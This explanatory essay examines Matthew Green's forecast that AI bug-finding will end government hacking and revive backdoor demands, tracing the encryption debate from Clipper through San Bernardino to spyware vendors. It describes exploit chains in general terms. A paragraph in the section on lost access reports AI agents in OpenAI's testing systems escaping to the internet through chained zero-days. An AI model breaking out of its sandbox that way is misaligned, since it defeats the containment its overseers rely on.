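# Matthew Green's argument that AI could make software too secure for government hacking

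## What does "going dark" mean, and how did hacking ease the fight over backdoors?

"Going dark" is the FBI's phrase for losing access to communications and data that a court has authorised it to obtain. Agents have the warrant, and sometimes the phone itself, but encryption keeps them from reading the data. Officials have usually proposed a backdoor, a way in that the maker builds into the product for the government. Security researchers and technology companies have opposed backdoors since the early 1990s. The fight eased in the United States after 2016, partly because the FBI found that it could get into phones through flaws in their software. In August 2026, the Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green warned in *Everything is about to “go dark”* that AI could soon make software too secure for this kind of hacking.

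### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. Most bugs, such as a button that shows up in the wrong colour, are not vulnerabilities. A buffer overflow often is. *Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2014) compares it to a clerk writing a name that is too long for its box on a form, so that the writing runs into the part only officials should fill in. A program makes the same error when it accepts more text than it has set aside memory for, and an attacker who chooses the extra text carefully can change what the program does next.

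An exploit is a working technique or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access. In the clerk's case, it is the specific overlong name that puts a forged approval in the official section. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, such as the one the FBI used to get into a terrorist's iPhone in 2016. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. It protects only the devices that install it, so a phone whose owner puts off updates still has flaws that the maker fixed months ago.

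End-to-end encryption means that only the communicating devices hold the keys, so the service provider cannot read the messages. WhatsApp works this way, so the company cannot give police the text of a message even if they have a warrant. A backdoor, often called exceptional access in technical writing, is a way deliberately built into a product for a government to reach otherwise protected data. For example, a messaging company would be building a backdoor if it kept a copy of every user's key for the police.

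Lawful hacking is a government breaking into a device or account under legal authority, usually a warrant. The FBI was doing this well before the public argument about it began. Bellovin and colleagues describe CIPAV, an FBI program that agents installed on a suspect's computer under a search warrant. It sent the computer's internet address and other identifying details back to the bureau. This kind of hacking uses a weakness that already exists in the target's software, while a backdoor adds a new weakness to every copy of the product, including copies used by people who are not suspects.

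### From wiretaps to locked phones

For most of the telephone's history, police needed neither backdoors nor hacking. As Bellovin and colleagues recount, an officer with a wiretap order connected a tape recorder to one pair of wires. By the 1990s digital lines, mobile phones and competing carriers had made this harder, and in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The act required phone companies to build a standard interception interface into their switches, and Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse them. CALEA was in effect a backdoor mandate for the phone network, but it placed few requirements on encryption. A carrier had to decrypt a customer's call only if it had supplied the encryption and held the key.

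The Clinton administration tried to deal with encryption separately, through the Clipper chip. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, a legal history and critique of the dispute, traces the plan to the National Security Agency's alarm at an encrypting telephone that AT&T was about to sell for $1,295. The NSA designed a chip for such phones that would let the government decrypt calls. Each chip had its own secret key, which was split between two government agencies. At the start of a call, the chip encrypted the key for that call with its own secret key and sent the result in a data field. An agent with a lawful order could identify the chip using a second key common to all the chips, get both parts of that chip's secret key from the agencies, and decrypt the conversation.

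Adoption was voluntary, and the government hoped its own purchases would make Clipper the standard. The Justice Department alone bought 9,000 of the phones, but the effort failed. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access while keeping the encryption. Monteiro points out that no one found a flaw in Clipper that exposed the encrypted calls themselves, and that the stronger opposition was commercial. American companies did not expect foreigners to buy a product whose keys Washington held. The same companies were fighting export rules that in practice limited the encryption they sold abroad to weak 40-bit keys. Those controls fell in 1999, according to a recent law article whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprints in *Crypto-Gram*.

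Encryption then spread more slowly than either side had expected. Monteiro cites an estimate that even in 2016 only 40 percent of internet traffic used TLS, the standard protection for web connections. When companies encrypted data on its way to their servers, they could still read it once it arrived, and so could an investigator with a warrant. The law article in Schneier's newsletter calls the years from about 2010 to 2015 a "golden age of surveillance".

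Green illustrates police surveillance before smartphones with *The Wire*, a television drama that began in 2002, in which Baltimore detectives listen to drug dealers on payphones and disposable mobiles. He remarks that hardly anything in their methods would have surprised an officer from 1989. Smartphones store data as well as carrying it, so a seized phone could give police months of messages and photographs that no wiretap had captured. Around 2010, however, Apple began to encrypt iPhone data with a key derived from the user's passcode, and Android phones soon followed.

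The change did not shut the police out at once. CNNMoney's *Apple says iOS 8 will shield your data from police* (2014) reported that Apple could still get around the passcode on earlier versions of the iPhone's operating system. Apple gave up that ability with iOS 8 in September 2014. Fortune (2014) reported that Apple now said it was "not technically feasible" to carry out government warrants for data on phones running iOS 8, although this did not apply to material that users stored on its iCloud servers.

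Companies also encrypted messages in transit. In 2011 Apple introduced iMessage, which used end-to-end encryption for texts between iPhones. WhatsApp had 600 million users by 2014, and in 2016 it turned on end-to-end encryption by default for all its users. Green puts their number by then at nearly a billion, while WhatsApp's announcement of 5 April 2016, *end-to-end encryption*, put it at more than a billion. The default mattered more than the exact count because criminals, who previously had to know how to find encryption, now got it without trying.

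### What Comey asked for in 2014

FBI officials had used the phrase "going dark" in Congress as early as 2011. It reached a wide public on 16 October 2014, a month after Apple's announcement, when FBI director James Comey spoke at the Brookings Institution in Washington. In *Going Dark*, Comey (2014) described two problems. The first was intercepting live communications, or "data in motion". CALEA covered telephone carriers and broadband providers, but thousands of newer companies had no duty to make their calls and messages interceptable. The second was getting access to "data at rest", meaning what suspects kept on their devices, which Apple and Google proposed to encrypt by default.

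His request on live communications was fairly definite. He wanted to settle whether companies outside CALEA should have to build in interception, and he called for a "regulatory or legislative fix" that would hold all providers to the same standard. He was vaguer about locked phones, asking the companies to pause and consider changing course, and he admitted that he did not have a perfect solution. He also objected to the word "backdoor". He said he wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear rules, that engineers would plan for at the design stage. This distinction was about legal procedure. In engineering terms, a deliberate way around the encryption is a backdoor even if court orders and clear rules govern its use, and the argument of the following years was largely about whether anyone could build one that only the right people could open.

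Comey considered several alternatives and found them all inadequate. Cloud backups do not hold everything on a phone, and the suspects with the most to hide are the most likely to turn them off. Metadata, such as records of who called whom and from where, does not include what they said. Guessing the passcode may cause the phone to erase its key. A man facing 30 years for child abuse offences would rather serve 30 days for contempt of court than obey an order to give up his passcode. Comey did not mention breaking in through software flaws, which the FBI did 17 months later.

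Comey's evidence was weaker than his rhetoric. He described several cases, including a murdered boy in Louisiana, a heroin ring in Kansas City and a fatal hit-and-run in Sacramento, but acknowledged that investigators had obtained the data in all of them. The cases show that phones hold valuable evidence, but not how often encryption had kept investigators from getting it. The FBI later tried to count locked phones and gave a figure of about 7,800 for 2017, but the cryptographer Bart Preneel notes in his slides for a 2026 course, *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026), that the true number was far lower, as the Washington Post reported in May 2018.

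### The San Bernardino iPhone

The test case came from a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, that killed 14 people and injured 17 others on 2 December 2015. The next day the FBI seized an iPhone 5C used by one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook. The FBI clearly had the right to search the phone, because it had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, the local government agency that employed Farook.

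A numeric passcode blocked access to the phone. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, which a computer could try quickly, but the phone imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after the tenth. Ten random guesses would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a four-digit code.

On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to switch off the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically instead of by finger, and remove any delay the software added between guesses. It did not require Apple to decrypt anything. The order suggested that Apple do this with a special version of the iPhone's system software, signed by Apple. The FBI could not simply write this software itself,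 because the phone would not run it without Apple's cryptographic signature. To limit the risk, the order required Apple to code the file to work only on this phone, and it allowed the company to keep the phone on its own premises while agents submitted their guesses remotely.

Apple refused the same day in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), an open letter from its chief executive. It called the software a backdoor and compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. Apple rejected the government's assurance that the tool would be used only once, on one phone. It argued that the technique, once created, could be used again on any number of devices, and that no one could guarantee its use would stay limited to this case. Apple also disputed the order's legal basis, the All Writs Act of 1789, a short general statute on the orders that federal courts may issue. If the act allowed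 this order, Apple argued, it could also allow an order to write surveillance software. According to Monteiro's summary of the filings, Apple added in court that the order was too burdensome and that forcing programmers to write code was compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

There was some reason to think Apple might win. On 29 February James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused a similar government request about another iPhone, holding that the All Writs Act did not authorise it. The government appealed, but in April it told the court that someone had supplied the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*.

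By then the California case was over too. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened inside the FBI. The unit working on Farook's phone handled ordinary criminal evidence. A different unit, which handled hacking for national security cases, had contacts at outside suppliers of hacking tools, but its chief did not start calling them until after a managers' meeting on 11 February. He knew that one supplier had spent many months on a method and was almost 90 percent of the way there, and he asked it to hurry. The supplier came forward on 16 March and demonstrated the technique to FBI leaders on 20 March. Prosecutors told the court the next day, and on 28 March they reported that the FBI had the data. On 29 March Pym signed the *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016), which ended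 the case without a ruling on whether the government could compel Apple to help.

The Washington Post soon reported that the FBI had paid a one-time fee for a previously undisclosed flaw, according to Meyer (2016) in *FBI Paid Hackers To Help Crack San Bernardino iPhone*. The supplier's name stayed secret for five years, and most observers guessed it was the Israeli company Cellebrite. It was Azimuth Security, an Australian firm, as Schneier (2021) noted in *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist’s iPhone* after the Post told the story. Azimuth started with a flaw in open-source code from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Apple used this code to let accessories connect through the iPhone's charging port. Exploiting the flaw gave the researchers initial access, and they linked other exploits to it. According to BGR's *How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's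 iPhone*, they tested the finished tool, which they named Condor, on a dozen phones, and the FBI paid $900,000 for it. The bureau then found "almost no useful information" on Farook's phone, according to Preneel.

Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, feared that some colleagues had not wanted to find the tool because they preferred a court victory over Apple, and her concern led to the inquiry. The Inspector General found no false testimony, since the FBI could not open the phone when Comey told Congress so. The report was more critical of the search. The chief of the criminal evidence unit could not say for certain whether anyone had consulted the national security unit, whose chief recalled him as "definitely not happy" that the case against Apple had to stop. That is one official's memory of another, and the two men disagreed about much else. Just Security's *A Damning Exoneration* nonetheless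 reads the report as confirming Hess's fears and calls the criminal evidence unit's efforts halfhearted. Even on the kinder reading, the government went to court believing that only Apple could help and was proved wrong in less than five weeks.

### The case for hacking instead

The computer scientists Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau had recommended this approach two years earlier in *Lawful Hacking*. They published it in April 2014, before Comey's speech, in response to an earlier FBI campaign to extend CALEA to internet services. They conceded that wiretapping would in time be in serious trouble, even if it was not yet.

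They opposed a mandate because an interception interface is itself a security hole, and they cited the unknown intruders who used the one in a Greek mobile network in 2004 and 2005 to listen to the prime minister. The software on suspects' devices already had many accidental flaws, and they argued that a mandate would add compulsory ones. They also argued that no American mandate would reach some of the most dangerous suspects, who use foreign or home-made software, or old versions without any interception feature. The government would therefore need the ability to hack even if Congress passed a mandate, so the mandate would be an added expense that needed its own justification.

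All of this depends on a steady supply of vulnerabilities, and Bellovin and colleagues argued that the supply would continue. A program tests conditions and takes one path or another, and each test can double the number of possible paths. Twenty tests can give more than a million paths and 40 more than a trillion. Real programs have far more than 40 tests, so no one can try every path. Better programming languages, mathematical methods and tighter management had each helped, but none had solved the problem. Designers had also tried to confine security to a small, carefully checked core, but this helped less than they had hoped because the cores had grown bigger than whole systems of the 1980s. Bellovin and colleagues concluded that computers would have exploitable vulnerabilities for the "foreseeable future". That was a reasonable forecast in 2014, but Green now doubts it.

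The proposal required police to report every flaw to the software's maker as soon as they found it, because a flaw that lets the FBI into a suspect's laptop also lets criminals into everyone else's. Bellovin and colleagues thought that investigators could work under this rule, since makers take weeks or months to issue patches and users are slow to install them. They cited research that put the average life of a zero-day exploit at 312 days. But they defined a zero-day as a flaw that the maker has not yet heard about, so the figure is weak evidence of how long an exploit stays useful after someone reports it.

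They acknowledged other difficulties. Agencies would be buying in a market where many of the other customers were criminals, their tools might get out and do harm elsewhere, and local police might lack the skill to use them. On balance, they preferred these problems to making everyone's communications less secure. Their proposal covered only the interception of live communications, not searches of stored files, so it did not directly address locked phones held as evidence. But the same reasoning applied to those phones, and the one in the San Bernardino case became a famous example.

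### What each side gained and gave up

There was never a signed agreement, but in 2016 the journalist Steven Levy, whom Monteiro quotes, described an understanding that the government would use warrants and its own codebreaking to get encrypted material, and would not demand that companies weaken their systems. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein answered that public policy is not bound by precedent, and that nothing prevented officials from reopening the question. Monteiro calls what followed 2016 a truce.

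For the FBI, the truce meant that it could get into at least some locked devices without a new law or the manufacturer's help. But hacking worked on fewer devices and was less certain to keep working than the front door Comey wanted. That front door would have served every police department with a warrant, whereas Condor cost $900,000 and worked on one model of phone. Such tools also stop working once the flaw they rely on is fixed. Mozilla fixed this one about a month after the FBI used it, BGR reports, apparently without knowing how it had been used. The bureau also lost its chance to set a legal precedent, which is why BGR describes officials as both relieved and disappointed.

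Apple and WhatsApp kept their encryption as they had designed it, and WhatsApp turned on its new default encryption for everyone one week after Pym vacated her order. But their users faced a less visible risk, because a government that relies on unknown flaws has a reason to keep them secret. In the San Bernardino case, Mozilla never learned that the FBI had paid for a way to exploit its code. In practice, the government adopted the hacking that Bellovin and colleagues had proposed, but not the immediate reporting of flaws that was supposed to make it safe for everyone else.

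Some intelligence veterans were content with the bargain. Preneel quotes a former NSA chief who said in 2015 that the agency had "mastered the problem" of having no Clipper chip by using bulk collection, metadata and other means. Law enforcement officials were less satisfied. Police lack the NSA's resources and need evidence they can use in court. In November 2017 the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, called for "responsible encryption" that would allow access with a judge's order. A year later Comey's successor at the FBI, Christopher Wray, argued that a country able to develop driverless cars could surely design devices that were both secure and open to lawful access. Congress did not require such devices, but Australia went further and passed an encryption law in December 2018.

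## What did Green argue in August 2026?

Green published his post on 14 August 2026, after a few days at USENIX Security, an academic conference in Baltimore. He worried that AI would make software "much too secure", a worry he himself called perverse. He expected American police and intelligence agencies to lose much of their capability quite suddenly and go back to demanding backdoors, which would also hurt people who care about security and privacy.

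Green did not number his steps, but there are seven, and most of them depend on the ones before.

| Step | Kind of claim | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encryption pushed agencies towards hacking. | History | Losing the ability to hack would not drive agencies back to backdoors. |
| 2. Hacking needs flaws that the software's maker has not fixed. | History | Fixing flaws would not cost agencies their access, so it would give them no new reason to demand backdoors. |
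| 3. AI lets defenders find and fix flaws on a large scale. | Technical forecast, already partly under way | Flaws would not run out, and nothing later in the argument would follow. |
| 4. Within about two years, major software is likely to run out of remotely exploitable flaws. | Technical forecast | Agencies would keep much of their capability, or lose it slowly enough to adjust. |
| 5. Agencies suddenly lose much of their capability. | Technical forecast | The demand for backdoors would have no new cause. |
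| 6. Governments press companies for backdoors again. | Political forecast | Companies would build no new backdoors for adversaries to find. |
| 7. The backdoors help foreign adversaries just as defence is improving. | Political forecast that rests on a technical claim | Backdoors might return, but they would do less harm than Green fears. |

Green gave no probabilities, but a chain this long can lead to a doubtful conclusion even if each forecast is likely. Suppose that each of the four forecasts from AI bug-fixing to renewed pressure has an 80 percent chance of coming true if the one before it does. The chance that all four come true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The chance that governments will demand backdoors could be higher, because they could do so for other reasons. Comey asked for access in 2014, when software had plenty of flaws. Green's prediction about backdoors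 could therefore come true even if flaws do not run out, though his explanation would be wrong.

### Why the demand for backdoors faded

Green's history starts with the spread of encryption and the San Bernardino case. Over the following decade, he wrote, agencies kept asking for exceptional access, but less urgently, because they and the manufacturers knew that agencies could buy a way in if they needed one badly enough. He named GrayKey, which unlocks phones, and Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group that breaks into them remotely. Apple and Google fixed flaws as soon as they learned of them, but people looking for flaws to exploit kept finding more.

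Green said agencies had stopped pushing for backdoors partly because academics and engineers had warned that adversaries could abuse them. But he feared that the pause was less a matter of principle than "a market that was just pricing supply". On this view, agencies had stopped because they could buy exploits at a price they could afford, rather than because the warnings had persuaded them, and they would start pushing again when the supply ran out.

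Green's political forecast depends on this reading, but he offered no testimony from officials or internal documents to support it. The San Bernardino case fits it well, since prosecutors dropped their demand on Apple as soon as the FBI had another way into the phone. But Rosenstein and Wray were still calling for access in 2017 and 2018, after the FBI had learned that it could buy what it needed, so a supply of exploits seems to have reduced the pressure for access without ending it. Green partly allowed for this, writing that the American debate mostly went into hibernation while the British one grew into something worse.

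### Why useful flaws might run out

Green begins his technical forecast with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and that proved unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. According to Green, the US government temporarily blocked its export and let only American agencies and trusted vendors use it. He thought the ban was mostly pointless because OpenAI had since shown that its models could find vulnerabilities too, and so had the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, which release models that anyone can download and run.

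If everyone has such models, it is not obvious that defenders should come out ahead. Green acknowledged that the news looked good for attackers at first glance, but he argued that defenders were making progress through a huge backlog of bugs, in some cases decades' worth. Software companies were also rebuilding the automated systems that test each code change, so that an AI model could scan for vulnerabilities before a human touched the program.

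Other people had already made this part of the argument, but Green added a date and a consequence for the police. In May, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, pointed to the 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found in Firefox with Mythos and then fixed. Those fixes permanently protect updated copies of Firefox against those flaws, whereas an attacker who finds a flaw can use it only until someone fixes it. The essay forecast that automatically finding and fixing vulnerabilities would become a normal part of writing software and make it much more secure. It also warned of a deluge of attacks in the meantime, some of them for espionage. On that view, AI might help government hackers a great deal before it hurt them.

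Green's boldest claim was that "major pieces of software are likely to run out of remotely-exploitable bugs" over the next two years, or by about August 2028. He had no count of the remaining flaws or measure of how fast they were disappearing, and he acknowledged the uncertainty by writing only that it "does feel likely" that the number of useful bugs has a ceiling and that defenders will reach it soon. The growing list of serious flaws found by AI does not settle whether he is right, because it could mean either that defenders are running out of flaws to find or that there are many more than anyone thought.

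How fast new flaws arrive also matters. In an invented example, a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws and its maker fixes 100 a month. If new code adds 20 flaws a month, the total falls by 80 a month and reaches zero in a little over a year, but if new code adds 100, the total never falls. Real flaws also get harder to find as the easy ones are fixed. Green's point about scanning code before release is therefore more important to his forecast than the backlog is, because scanning would keep the number of new flaws low.

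He probably also assumed that the models would keep improving. In a post on 29 July, two weeks earlier, he wrote that they were getting better quickly and that he saw no evidence yet of a ceiling. He also wrote there that a model helping with advanced research could still go from useful to clueless without warning.

### What agencies would lose

A remotely exploitable flaw is one that an attacker can use over a network, without touching the device. Pegasus needs such flaws, but GrayKey does not, because police use it on phones they have already seized. The FBI's supplier also had physical access to the San Bernardino phone and got in through its charging port. So police could still unlock seized phones even if Green's forecast came true. The same AI tools can look for flaws that require physical access, and those may run out too, but Green gave no separate argument for that. Losing only the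 remotely exploitable flaws would be a bigger threat to intelligence services, which spy from a distance, than to police who have a warrant and the phone itself.

Green also limited his prediction that agencies would go dark. It covered a large category of "advanced (well-maintained)" devices and software, which excludes old phones and anything whose owner does not install updates. His later writing suggests that this exclusion might be large. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) describes how AI agents inside OpenAI's testing systems got onto the internet that spring through a chain of zero-days in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the machine in July, they did not patch a flaw in its Linux kernel, the core of its operating system, that had been public for weeks. If a leading AI company can leave a known flaw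 open during a security incident, many suspects will do the same with their phones.

The word "suddenly" also needs support. If an agency lost its hacking tools over ten years, it could retrain its investigators and find other sources of evidence. Losing them in two years would leave it with open cases, warrants it could not carry out and a strong complaint to take to Congress. Green's political forecast depends on agencies losing their tools quickly, or at least on officials believing that they are.

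### From lost access to weaker security

Green argued that once the easily found flaws are gone, agencies will need access much more urgently, and demands for deliberate backdoors will resume in earnest. He predicted "enormous pressure" on companies to redesign their systems so that governments can get in.

Green moved quickly from pressure to backdoors, but pressure does not always produce them. The FBI pressed Apple hard in 2016 and got nothing from the company. For pressure to lead to a backdoor, a legislature has to mandate one, a court has to order one, or companies have to give in. Green did not predict which of these would happen, or that any of them would. He wrote of "potential" backdoors and called the results unpredictable.

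His argument about the harm is more developed. He thought some governments would want backdoors partly to spy on other governments. Before AI, a country might have hidden one in a product it sold abroad without anyone noticing. Now buyers can search the product with AI, so the plan will probably work less well. They may also stop buying, and Green said other governments might give up American software entirely. American companies had the same fear about the Clipper chip in the 1990s.

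That would leave the backdoors mainly in the countries that asked for them. The United States would have weakened its own systems and gained little access to anyone else's, and foreign intelligence services would have a new way to attack American communications. Green considered this the worst part, calling it "deliberate self-sabotage" just as defenders were finally getting their own security under control.

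AI that can find every important flaw should also find a legally mandated backdoor, but the company would already know about the backdoor and would not be free to remove it. Outsiders would be searching for flaws as well. As AI eliminated the accidental ones, a foreign service would have more reason to concentrate on the one that the law kept open.

### What Green does not claim

Green's claim was about "useful" bugs. Many vulnerabilities are of no use to someone attacking from a distance, so a program could keep thousands of bugs and still have none that would help the makers of Pegasus. He doubted that defenders will find every bug, and remarked that even the number of bugs in a piece of code is probably uncomputable, meaning that no general procedure could work it out. He also did not dispute the point made by Bellovin and colleagues that no one can check every path through a real program,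 which puts him closer to them than his headline suggests.

Green thought it was obviously great that software might run out of exploitable bugs, but he worried about how governments would react. He did not argue for making software less secure, leaving flaws unpatched for the police, or sparing agencies the loss of hacking as a tool.

Green was writing about flaws in software, not the mathematics of encryption. AI might threaten that mathematics too, and by October Green had written posts about this that Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, called "rather pessimistic". Schneier said he was more hopeful.

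Green had no solution. On the question of what to do, he wrote, "I honestly have no idea". He was not calling on experts to rally behind a plan, and could only hope that people would make the right choices this time because those choices were right. This is a weak ending for a warning about national policy, but it is consistent with his diagnosis. If good arguments from experts were never the main thing that prevented backdoors, more good arguments will not be enough to prevent them next time.

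### How the argument spread

Zack Whittaker summarised and recommended the post within two days, in the 16 August issue of his newsletter, this week in security (2026). He compared the loss of access Green predicted to the years after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, when police had also complained that technology was shutting them out. Green expected governments to find hacking much harder soon, but Whittaker's lead story that week was about governments planning to do more of it. The Trump administration was about to let vetted American companies carry out surveillance and destructive cyberattacks against criminal groups abroad, and Germany was seeking new hacking powers for its spy agencies.

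On 31 August, TechCrunch reported on the debate that the post had started, including replies from people who knew the exploit trade. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, published on 7 September, Ofonagoro (2026) retold the argument for TechRepublic's business readers as a problem of supply. Agencies and their suppliers would compete for flaws with the AI systems that software makers use to remove them, and the agencies could lose even if encryption got no stronger.

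Ofonagoro wrote that the supply "could shrink", while Green had written that it was likely to run out in major software. The weaker claim is easier to defend but leads less directly to backdoors. A shrinking supply would presumably make exploits more expensive, but an agency with a large budget might simply pay more. Green's forecast of a sudden loss depends on a shortage so severe that even those agencies could not buy the exploits they need.

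## How do governments hack devices, and what do they need for it?

Governments hack phones mainly by sending spyware to a phone that its owner is still using, or by seizing the phone and attaching it to equipment that gets past the lock. Spyware can copy messages for weeks as they arrive, while a seized phone gives investigators whatever was on it when they took it. Both methods usually need flaws that the maker has not fixed. These flaws are often in different parts of the phone, so a shortage of one kind would not necessarily mean a shortage of the other.

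### Spyware from a distance

To infect a phone remotely, an operator has to get it to process hostile data. This can be a web page that the target opens from a link, or a message that the phone's software processes on arrival. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the owner does not have to do anything. Graphite, a spyware tool from the Israeli-founded company Paragon Solutions, can work this way, according to *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026), an NPR report published by Wyoming Public Media.

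End-to-end encryption does not stop such a tool. The phone has to decrypt messages to show them to its owner, and spyware with enough control of the phone can read them once they are decrypted. Graphite can take messages from Signal, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, according to 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*, an article about the tool's sale to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

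One flaw rarely gives an attacker this much control of a modern phone. The phone runs each app in a sandbox, which stops the app from reading other apps' data or changing the system. An attacker who takes over the browser therefore controls little more than the browser. To reach the rest of the phone, he needs another flaw, often in the operating system's kernel. Phones also load the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, so he may need a further flaw to find it. A sequence of exploits that each defeat one layer of protection is called an exploit chain.

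In a well-known example from August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He sent the link, unopened, to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that it led to NSO Group's Pegasus spyware and a chain of three zero-days. The first let a web page run the attacker's code in the iPhone's browser, the second revealed where the kernel was in memory, and the third gave the attacker control of it. Apple fixed all three about two weeks after the messages arrived.

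A chain stops working when the maker fixes any one of its flaws, unless the operator has a replacement. Suppose each of three flaws has a 10 percent chance of being fixed within a year, and the fixes are independent. The chance that the chain survives the year is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Defenders can therefore disable many of an agency's tools without finding every flaw.

Spyware does more than break into a device. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, distinguishes the exploit, which provides access, from the implant, which maintains that access and carries out the operator's instructions. Spyware companies sell the two together. When a patch breaks an exploit, the company can keep most of the implant and look for another exploit, so a single patch usually interrupts the company's business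 without ending it.

### Opening a seized phone

Police who have the phone can attack it through the charging port or while it is starting up. The flaws they need depend partly on whether the owner has unlocked the phone since it last restarted. Before the first unlock, most of the data is encrypted with keys that the phone cannot derive without the passcode. After that unlock, the phone keeps many of those keys available so that apps can work while the screen is locked. An exploit that gets past the lock screen and gains enough control of the system can then copy much of the data without the passcode.

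If the phone has just restarted, investigators usually have to guess the passcode, which requires a flaw that gets around the limits on guessing. Newer iPhones enforce those limits in a separate security processor, which the San Bernardino iPhone 5C lacked. Extracting data from a seized phone may therefore also require a chain of exploits, one to run code on the phone and another to reach the data or bypass the guessing limits. Even if an exploit removes those limits completely, a long passcode of letters and numbers may have too many possibilities to try.

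Neither method always needs a zero-day. Ablon and Bogart write that many, and perhaps most, offensive operations use flaws that are already public, because attackers need zero-days mainly against targets who keep their software patched. Some old products also contain flaws that the RAND study calls "immortal" because the maker no longer issues updates to fix them.

### Who finds the flaws

Software has many bugs, but only a small share are useful for hacking. Ablon and Bogart cite an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, falling by a factor of 10 to 100 after thorough review. On those figures, a carefully reviewed program of a million lines could still have 30 to 2,000 bugs. Most would not be vulnerabilities, and an attacker could use only some of those that were. A researcher might find a buffer overflow and then discover that no path through the program triggers it.

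Large intelligence agencies such as the NSA employ their own researchers to do this work. Agencies can also buy exploits from brokers such as Crowdfense, a company in the United Arab Emirates that buys them from independent researchers. Spyware firms such as NSO and Paragon sell complete systems that customers can run without knowing how the exploits work. Paragon told ICE that its technology was "developed in-house by elite teams of researchers and developers", according to documents that 404 Media obtained. It also offered a security team to help customers avoid exposure. Forensic firms such as Cellebrite and the maker of GrayKey sell police the equipment for opening seized phones.

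Agencies that depend on outside suppliers may get tools that stop working sooner. Exploits that the group in the RAND study bought from third parties lasted 1.4 years on average, compared with 6.9 years for all its exploits. The study did not establish why, but one plausible reason is that a seller can offer the same exploit to several customers, and each customer who uses it raises the risk of discovery. If that is right, a local police force would run short of working exploits before the NSA did.

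### What the contracts show

American agencies do not publish a regular count of the devices they hack, so their purchases are the best public guide to how much they do it. Federal procurement data show that ICE has set aside $96 million over five years for Cellebrite's extraction systems (Neal, 2026, *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech*). The agency says it will use them in criminal investigations of "non-cooperative subjects". Its previous Cellebrite deal, signed in 2019, was for $35.5 million. ICE spent nearly all of that and paid the company another $11.1 million while they negotiated the new deal.

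The new contract averages $19.2 million a year, and its total value is 48 times the $2 million that ICE agreed to pay Paragon in 2024. ICE may not spend it all, and the total does not show how many phones agents open, but the agency appears to extract data from seized phones routinely and use spyware only occasionally. Green's forecast was about remotely exploitable flaws, which these figures suggest account for the smaller part of ICE's hacking. The balance may be very different in intelligence services, whose spending is mostly secret.

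The Biden administration froze the Paragon contract in October 2024, a week after news of it broke, according to the digital rights group Access Now. Officials wanted to check whether it complied with Executive Order 14093. That 2023 order bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. Under the Trump administration, ICE reactivated the contract in August 2025 and closed it out on 20 January 2026.

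That did not settle whether ICE uses spyware. On 1 April 2026 its acting director, Todd Lyons, told Democratic lawmakers that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations, and had certified that it complied with the 2023 order. Access Now took this to mean Paragon's tool. But in May the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, told NPR that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that had acquired it. The department would not say whether ICE could still get Paragon's tools through a third party, or whether it was using another vendor. ICE has found 673 pages of records that may be relevant to 404 Media's lawsuit, but its first release was 77 pages, most heavily redacted.

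### Spyware against journalists and activists

Paragon presents itself as more ethical than other spyware companies. It told ICE that it sold only to government agencies in countries it had approved after checking their commitment to democracy, human rights and the rule of law. But in early 2025, WhatsApp found that Paragon's customers had used Graphite to target about 90 WhatsApp users, including journalists and activists, in various countries.

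The best evidence comes from Italy. In June 2025, Citizen Lab published forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the iPhones of at least two European journalists, including the Italian Ciro Pellegrino, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*. The researchers found an indicator linking both infections to the same Paragon customer. Italian prosecutors have also confirmed that journalists and activists were among the targets, Wyoming Public Media reports.

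Paragon said it ended its contracts with Italian intelligence agencies after the authorities declined its help in finding out whether someone had used the tool against a journalist. This suggests the company could choose its customers but could not easily check what they did afterwards. Italy is a democracy with independent courts, so choosing customers by their form of government was not enough to prevent abuse. Operators of commercial spyware have also targeted American politicians and officials, which was one reason for Biden's restrictions. A phone with no exploitable flaws would protect people like Mansoor and Pellegrino better than a vendor's promises.

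### Warrants for remote searches

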